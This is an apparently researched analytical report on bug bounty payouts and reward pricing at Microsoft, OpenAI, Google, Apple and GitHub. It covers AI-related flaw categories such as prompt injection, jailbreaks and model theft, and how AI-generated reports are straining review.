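Microsoft's bounty year runs from July to June. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounties in Past Year* gives a total of $16.6 million for the year to June 2024, and the technology site Digitpatrox gives the number of researchers. Microsoft reported $17 million for the following year. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers the latest year.

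| Year to June | Total paid | Researchers paid | Eligible reports | Mean per researcher | Mean per eligible report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16.6 million | 343 | Not found | $48,400 | Not found |
| 2025 | $17 million | 344 | 1,469 | $49,400 | $11,600 |
| 2026 | Over $20 million | 562 | 2,531 | $35,600 | $7,900 |

In the latest year, the number of researchers rose by 63% and the number of eligible reports by 72%, but total payments rose by only 18%. The mean payment per report fell by about a third. Lower-paid reports that came in after Microsoft widened its bounties explain only part of the fall. Without those 300 or so reports and the $800,000 they earned, the mean is about $8,600, still a quarter below the year before. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says that Microsoft partly credits AI for the increase in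 submissions. Researchers using AI tools may be finding more flaws of lower value, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

None of these figures separates Copilot or AI from everything else. Abdullahi puts the largest single award of the latest year at $200,000. That award was almost certainly not for Copilot, because Microsoft caps awards in its cloud programmes at $100,000. It pays more, up to $250,000, only for flaws in devices and in software that customers run themselves.

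The closest figure to a total for AI flaws comes from Microsoft's Zero Day Quest contest, which also covers cloud services. *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and more than $1.6 million in awards, out of a possible $4 million. The awards made up 9% of the bounties Microsoft paid for the year. Microsoft was paying double for Copilot flaws at the time, and in April 2025 it said it would keep doing so. It probably cut its rewards for AI-specific flaws a month later.

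Microsoft's 2026 Zero Day Quest contest paid $2.3 million of a possible $5 million for about 700 submissions. Kovacs reports in *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* that the contest uncovered about 80 high-impact flaws in cloud and AI services. The findings Microsoft chose to describe were mostly conventional: exposed credentials, server-side request forgery, and weak isolation between customers. The whole $2.3 million therefore shouldn't be counted as payment for AI-specific flaws, though some of it may have been.

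The contests are also a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher earns. Microsoft limited the 2026 live event to 45 people who had either recently received an award for a critical or high-impact cloud or AI flaw, or had ranked among the top earners in an earlier round.

### OpenAI's averages

OpenAI publishes no total for its bounties, but Bugcrowd displays a count of rewarded flaws and a recent average.

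| Date | Programme | Flaws rewarded so far | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2023 | Security | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| March 2025 | Security | 209 | Not reported |
| Late March 2026 | Security | 417 | $590.95 over three months |
| Late March 2026 | Safety | 2 | $500 |

The 2023 average comes from the programme's first day. Pringle noted that most payments were between $200 and $300, but one was $6,500. If all 14 flaws earned a reward, the total was about $18,000. The $6,500 payment was more than a third of that, and the other 13 averaged $887.

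eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) supplies the count for March 2025, and Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, the figures for 2026. OpenAI rewarded about as many flaws in the year between those counts as in the previous two, at an average of around 17 a month. The recent average was only 0.6% of the advertised $100,000 maximum.

The average is low partly because raising the maximum probably did not increase ordinary rewards. eWeek reported that access control flaws earned between $400 and $13,000 during the promotion in spring 2025. Those amounts are exactly double the lowest ordinary reward and the top ordinary reward for critical flaws in 2023, which suggests that ordinary rewards had not changed. On the 2023 scale, $590.95 is near the bottom of the range for a medium-severity flaw.

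Multiplying the 417 flaws by each of the two known averages gives a rough total for the security bounty's first three years:

- at $590.95 each: about $246,000
- at $1,287.50 each: about $537,000

A few very large awards could push the true figure above this range. Most of the money presumably went to conventional flaws. Payments have probably risen since OpenAI increased its base rewards in November 2026, but Pogorelec gives no new average.

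The safety bounty had paid about $1,000 in total when Quinn wrote, a few days after its public launch. A later total would allow a better comparison with the security bounty.

Anthropic paid $150,000 in its two jailbreak rounds with published totals, in 2024 and February 2025. Amazon had paid over $55,000 for flaws in AI applications by the time it announced its private Nova bounty. Together with Google's $890,000 and OpenAI's $1,000, these payments total about $1.1 million. The sum omits Microsoft, Meta and undisclosed payments from private programmes, and Amazon's figure may include conventional flaws.

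### Rejected reports and uneven pay

The average reward depends heavily on which reports a company counts. Google's cloud programme processed 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid 143 people about $3.5 million. That is nearly $2,000 per report or $24,500 per paid researcher, but neither figure is the typical reward for an accepted flaw, because one person may send several accepted reports and many of the 1,774 may have earned nothing.

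Few programmes publish enough to calculate a rejection rate. Google's open-source programme is an exception. Heise reports that it rewarded 62 of 192 reports in 2025, or 32%. Bugcrowd's counts for OpenAI include only flaws that earned a reward, and Microsoft's yearly counts include only eligible reports. Microsoft's contest counts include all submissions, so the 2025 contest averaged about $2,700 per submission, while eligible reports that year averaged $11,600.

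Rejection rates probably also vary over time. ITPro reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bounty in 2026 after receiving dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability. More reports like these would lower the average payout per submission even if researchers found as many real flaws as before.

Averages also don't show how unevenly companies distribute the money. According to SecurityWeek, the top researcher on Google's leaderboard earned $811,000 in 2025, almost as much as Google paid everyone for AI flaws. The mean for all 747 paid researchers was $22,900. Google gives no median, so half of them may have earned far less. Microsoft's mean of $35,600 has the same limitation and leaves out everyone who searched and earned nothing.

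### Few flaws or few hunters

Low total payments for AI flaws could mean that the products contain few eligible flaws, that few people look for them, or that the price per flaw is low. Google's first-year results suggest that few people were looking. It received about 150 AI reports that year, compared with the 1,774 reports its cloud programme processed in 2025. One in six of the AI reports led to an important improvement, which is hard to explain if there were few flaws to find.

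The Tokyo event is stronger evidence. Invited researchers filed 70 reports there, which Heise describes as valid. That was about half as many as the open programme had received in its first year, but the researchers earned more than seven times as much. Google's AI products evidently contained flaws worth paying for that the open programme had not yet brought in.

Some of those flaws may have been new, since Google had added AI features to more of its products by April 2025. The participants were a selected group working on a single subject, so their results don't show how many flaws an ordinary researcher could find. Google publishes the number of people it paid for cloud flaws but does not appear to do so for AI flaws. Without that number and the hours people spent searching, outsiders can't tell how much of the 2025 rise came from more people searching and how much from more flaws.

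## What the prices say about how vendors value each risk

Within one reward table, a higher price usually means that the vendor considers the flaw more serious. The link is much weaker between tables or from one year to the next, because vendors also change prices when flaws become easier to find, when reports pile up, or when they want a large figure to attract attention. Google cut its base reward for memory flaws in Chrome in May 2026 and quadrupled it in October, though such a flaw could do a Chrome user the same harm in either month.

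### What a price can show

Vendors mostly explain their prices by impact. In the rules of its Abuse programme, Google ties the reward to the damage an attack could do and the probability that it works. In a post that Miliani quotes, the company said the goal of its separate AI programme was to "focus researchers on the most impactful AI issues". OpenAI said its March 2025 increase to $100,000 "reflects our commitment to rewarding meaningful, high-impact security research", according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. When Microsoft extended its online services severity scale to Copilot, it said it wanted to treat Copilot as rigorously as its other services. These statements don't explain why a particular row pays $5,000 rather than $15,000.

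A vendor has no reason to pay more for a report than the fix is worth to it, and it will get few reports if it pays less than a researcher's time is worth, so the price should fall between those two limits. Google lists $20,000 for a rogue action, which suggests that such a report is worth at least that much to the company, but the report could be worth ten times as much and Google could still list the same price.

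Suppose two flaws would each cost a vendor $1 million if an attacker found them first. A skilled researcher needs 20 hours to find one and 500 to find the other. At $100 an hour, the researcher needs at least $2,000 for the first and $50,000 for the second. A vendor equally concerned about both could reasonably offer 25 times as much for the second.

The table sets the simple reading beside five rival explanations.

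| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor fears the harm more | Prices follow the damage, whatever the technique | Google pays more for rogue actions than for false entries in an assistant's memory | Chrome prices fell and rose within five months |
| The flaw is cheap to find | Prices fall as tools improve | Google's 2026 Chrome cuts | OpenAI raised its security rewards the same year |
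| The flaw is hard to fix | Little or no reward where the vendor can't close the hole | Most programmes exclude jailbreaks | OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| The vendor expects many reports | Low prices and limits on who may submit | GitHub's 2026 restructuring | Google's AI bounty drew only about 150 reports in its first year |
| Other buyers bid for the flaw | High prices where an outside market exists | Attacks on iPhones and Pixel phones | Microsoft pays more for prompt injection than for code injection in Dynamics 365 |
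| The figure is for publicity | A high maximum and unchanged ordinary rewards | OpenAI's increase of March 2025 | Google has paid $250,000 for a Chrome attack |

The other buyers are mainly exploit brokers, which buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower set of flaws. A prompt injection against an online assistant is probably a poor purchase for a broker because the vendor can change the assistant for every user at once.

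### Model theft at Google

In its reward matrix, Google pays much more for reports of rogue actions and sensitive data theft than for reports of model theft, which it caps at $5,000. The simplest interpretation is that Google worries more about harm to its users than about losing a model.

The rival explanations don't account well for the low reward for model theft. Recovering a model's exact parameters by querying it is presumably much harder than hiding an instruction in an email, so a price based on search time would put model theft at the top. Google can't expect many such reports, so volume doesn't explain the low reward either. A competitor might pay a fortune for the weights, which should push the price up. If Google wanted publicity, a huge reward for stealing its best model would attract it with little risk of having to pay. Only difficulty of repair might explain a low price, since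 Google may have to restrict how customers use a model to stop it leaking. But prompt injection is also hard to repair, and Google pays up to $20,000 for prompt injections with the worst results.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the simple reading, though only as a rough ranking. Particle.news lists the same $5,000 cap for phishing enablement, model theft and context manipulation. Google is unlikely to be equally worried about all three. More likely, it set one cap for the more serious abuse issues and included model theft among them. If so, the $5,000 reflects how Google categorized model theft more than how much it thinks its weights are worth.

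### Microsoft's cut

Microsoft cut the maximum reward in the AI-specific rows of its Copilot table from $30,000 to $8,000, possibly because those rows now cover less. Since Microsoft added rows for conventional flaws in early 2025, a researcher whose injected prompt does serious damage can try to claim the reward for that damage in another row. The cut therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft considers prompt injection less important than it once did.

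We can choose between these explanations by comparing the rewards for particular attacks before and after the change. A report of an injected prompt that runs code on a Microsoft server could earn $30,000 before the cut and probably still can, as code injection. For that attack, Microsoft seems to have moved the reward without reducing it. A report of an injected prompt that steals another user's conversations also used to earn up to $30,000. It now earns up to $8,000 in the AI-specific row, or up to $12,000 if Microsoft accepts it in the conventional row for information disclosure. The maximum is lower in either row, so Microsoft did not simply move that reward.

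The move to paying by impact explains the new structure of the table, but not the lower price for data theft. The drop may partly correct a price that was too high. Microsoft had offered the same $30,000 for three very different classes of flaw, and it set that amount on the day it announced its first Zero Day Quest contest, when it wanted researchers' attention. If Microsoft does accept data theft attacks as information disclosure, it in effect has one price for leaks from a consumer chatbot, whatever the technique.

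Microsoft still offers $30,000 for the same two classes in Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, which is harder to reconcile with a general loss of interest in AI flaws. The difference fits the simple reading quite well. Companies keep customer records and sales data in those products, so a theft there could do more damage and lose Microsoft large contracts.

Microsoft may also have made the cut partly because it learned from a contest that Copilot injections were easy to find. The contest drew more than 600 submissions and had probably just ended when Microsoft made the cut. But it also covered cloud services, and Microsoft has published neither a reason for the cut nor a count of prompt injection reports. The evidence favours a change in how Microsoft pays, plus a real reduction for data theft in one product.

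### Hijacked agents at OpenAI

OpenAI pays a maximum of $7,500 for agent abuse, compared with $30,000 for an ordinary critical security flaw and $100,000 for an exceptional one. In 2023, the company argued that it can't directly fix model safety issues, as quoted by TechRadar. That argument explains why OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but it explains the $7,500 maximum less well because, according to SecurityWeek, a report can earn that amount only if it includes clear steps to fix or limit the problem.

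A large number of valid reports doesn't explain the low price either. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewarded flaws since the safety programme began in July 2025. The paper's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also considers two others: too few people know about the programme, or OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. The low price may also have kept the count down, since a researcher who can earn $30,000 for a permission flaw has little reason to spend weeks on an agent.

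Potential harm may explain part of the gap, since a faulty permission check can expose every customer at once. OpenAI's $50,000 prize for jailbreaking its biology safeguards also fits this explanation. Such a jailbreak works entirely through the model and may be very hard to fix, but OpenAI pays for it, presumably because the worst outcome is a biological weapon. The company is willing to pay more for an AI-specific flaw than for an ordinary critical one when the potential harm is severe enough.

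The programme's age probably matters too. OpenAI's security bounty also started with modest rewards, so the present gap may exist partly because this programme is new and OpenAI hasn't repriced it yet.

### A million dollars for an AI server

The highest AI-related rewards are for breaking into the servers that run AI, such as Apple's $1 million for Private Cloud Compute and Meta's $300,000 for WhatsApp's Private Processing. These rewards are weak evidence of how vendors value the risk, because several explanations fit them. A compromised server could expose many users' requests. Such an attack is also very hard to build, and the vendor can usually fix the flaw once it learns of it. A large reward also helps advertise a service whose main selling point is privacy.

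Apple's two top rewards are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. A single attack on Private Cloud Compute might expose many people, while an attacker has to aim a phone exploit at each victim. If Apple set rewards by total harm alone, the server reward would probably be at least as high as the device reward. But in 2025 Apple raised its top device reward to $2 million and left the server reward at $1 million. Outside demand could plausibly explain the difference, since spyware companies buy phone exploits and no comparable market is known for attacks on Apple's AI servers.

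Apple paid Sentry's researcher $150,000, so publicity can't be the only reason for these rewards. But that payment was for one of the lower rows, and the million-dollar figure is a less certain guide to what Apple would pay in practice. Both figures are for conventional flaws, so neither shows how much Apple fears a prompt injection.

### The case for higher rewards

"The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs", a critique of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, calls them "too narrow in scope and ambition". It gives Google's maximum as $20,000, which is the top base reward, and argues that Google should also pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. It calls for all three companies to offer more for the most serious flaws, such as one that would let a person with no expertise build a chemical or biological weapon from start to finish. It concedes that this almost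 certainly doesn't apply to current models. It suggests that companies write the rewards into their responsible scaling policies, which are their published commitments to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable.

The post criticizes Google's maximum reward and what Google leaves out. It doesn't argue that $15,000 is too little for a flaw that lets an attacker steal someone's email, or compare Google's AI rewards with its rewards for websites. Its strongest practical proposal may also be the easiest to carry out. It suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid, so researchers can judge whether a search is worth their time.

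Google bases its position on jailbreaks on the purpose of its bounty program, which it says, in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, is to encourage people to report security flaws and abuse issues directly. That is a reason to handle offensive or false output outside the program, but it doesn't determine how much Google should pay for the flaws it accepts.

Researchers have had more visible success complaining about Chrome's rewards. Gangwar reported that in October 2026 Google raised the browser's base reward and set rewards of $4,000 for certain crashes and controlled memory reads in Chrome's more important processes, and up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws. The complaints may have contributed to the reversal, but Google might equally have found that the lower rewards brought in fewer of the reports it wanted.

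### What Google got for tripling its rewards

The best evidence on whether higher AI rewards would produce better reports comes from Google's July 2024 reward increase. Wang and colleagues compared 957 flaws from 487 researchers in the general and cloud programmes, where listed rewards went up, with 367 flaws from 199 researchers in the Abuse and open-source programmes, where reward tables hadn't changed. They ended the main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools became popular with bug hunters and before several other companies changed their rewards.

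For each group of flaws, they calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws per month divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the payment doubles the number of flaws.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
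| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional report quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive products (tier 0) | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The approximate tier 0 figures follow from other numbers in the study. They imply that Google had received only about six reports of such flaws in the previous 18 months, so a few more or fewer would change the elasticity a great deal, which is why its interval is wide. Average payments also rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, whose reward tables did not change, so a change in the average payment partly reflects which flaws people reported.

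The overall result is less encouraging for a vendor. Google's monthly spending on these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, and it received about 13 more flaws a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional flaw cost Google:

($202,000 − $53,000) ÷ 13 ≈ $11,500

That is almost three times the new average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. A vendor that knows this will raise rewards only where researchers respond to higher pay. The reward for a risk can therefore stay low even if the vendor takes the harm seriously. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws from the data as a check, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in the most valuable flaws remained.

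After the increase, researchers who had reported to the programme before accounted for a larger share of the tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant, which would explain why the increase drew a few very productive newcomers but no larger crowd. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and move towards higher pay. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, so tripling the top reward does little to change what they find.

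The study doesn't measure how researchers respond to higher rewards for AI flaws, because Google handled those flaws in the Abuse programme, which was in the comparison group. Later data, through September 2025, show more exceptional reports in the untreated programmes, mostly about AI products that Google had added as targets that year. So good AI reports increased before the October 2025 programme raised prices, apparently because researchers had more to test. Using the elasticity of 7.24 to predict the effect of a higher price for prompt injection would be very optimistic.

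### Cheaper discovery, costlier review

AI tools have since reduced the time it takes to find some flaws, including ones that earn large bounties. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* that researchers at the security firm XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a full chain of Chrome flaws in six days. The bounty works out at more than $40,000 a day. According to Developments Today's *The vulnerability market is entering a new phase*, independent researcher Joseph Thacker had submitted about three times as many bugs as a year earlier and speculated that a company like Google might end up paying out two to ten times as much.

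If vulnerabilities become easier to find, a vendor can offer less and still attract reports. Google has said that this affects its prices. It is retiring bonuses for techniques that "AI has made almost routine" and paying more for attacks that AI still can't produce, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. In the 2026 revision that cut the Chrome rewards, Google also raised its top reward for stealing data from an Android phone's secure element (a chip that guards secrets such as encryption keys) from $250,000 to $375,000, SecurityWeek reported.

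Writing a report now takes even less effort than finding a flaw. Google warned in March 2026 about AI-generated reports of imaginary or trivial bugs, months before it stopped accepting product reports in its open-source programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports" (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*).

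Engineers still have to check each report, so the vendor's cost per valid flaw can rise even as AI makes flaws easier for researchers to find. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a month, of which 30 are valid, and spends $400 checking each report. Review costs $1,333 per valid flaw. If AI raises the total to 500 reports, of which 50 are valid, review costs $4,000 per valid flaw, before any reward. The company then has a reason to cut its rewards even if its estimate of the harm from each flaw hasn't changed.

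GitHub faced this problem in 2026. In an earlier post that year, GitHub said that AI and other new tools had lowered the barrier to entry for security research, which it considered good in many ways, but that submissions had grown across the industry. Its July restructuring set these rewards for reports submitted from July 27:

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
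| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 4 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 3.75 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | At least 3 |

GitHub pays invited researchers more for their reliability, not for the harm a flaw could cause, since a critical flaw does the same damage whoever reports it. "You earn more by submitting better," GitHub told researchers. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Seven low-severity findings earn only $1,750 at the public rate, so access to the higher rates may be worth far more than the findings themselves. People without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to the public programme.

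Quality multipliers are another way to pay for reliability, and unlike a general price cut, they can discourage poor reports without driving away experts. Suppose someone sends machine-written reports that cost $5 each and have a 2% chance of being valid. Those reports lose money only if a flat reward is below $250. An expert who spends 20 hours on a search, values their time at $100 an hour and has a 50% chance of success needs at least $4,000. Lowering a flat reward would therefore drive away the expert long before it stopped the machine-written reports.

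Suppose the company instead pays $4,000 for a complete report and a tenth of that for an incomplete one, the proportion Microsoft adopted in October 2026. If the machine-written reports are incomplete, each has an expected return of $8, down from $80 at the flat rate. The expert's return doesn't change. But the sender still makes a $3 profit on each report, which may be why GitHub also limits the number of submissions from people without a track record.

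A multiplier works only if it rewards something a chatbot can't easily fake. In early 2025, Google paid extra for reports that explained the root cause and proposed a fix. It has since told Chrome researchers, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that AI makes long write-ups effortless and that it wants "concrete proof that a bug exists". Microsoft still asks for a detailed technical analysis, but it also requires a reliable demonstration, which is probably the better filter. A demonstration is easy to check when it is a program that crashes Chrome, but a prompt injection may need many trials.

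Limits on the number of reports can also block good ones. The security firm Bynario used AI to find a serious flaw in Apple's macOS that let a remote attacker run commands with full control of the computer. It couldn't report the flaw promptly because it had already filed 50 bugs in three weeks and reached Apple's cap, The Next Web reported. Apple contacted the firm and fixed the flaw.
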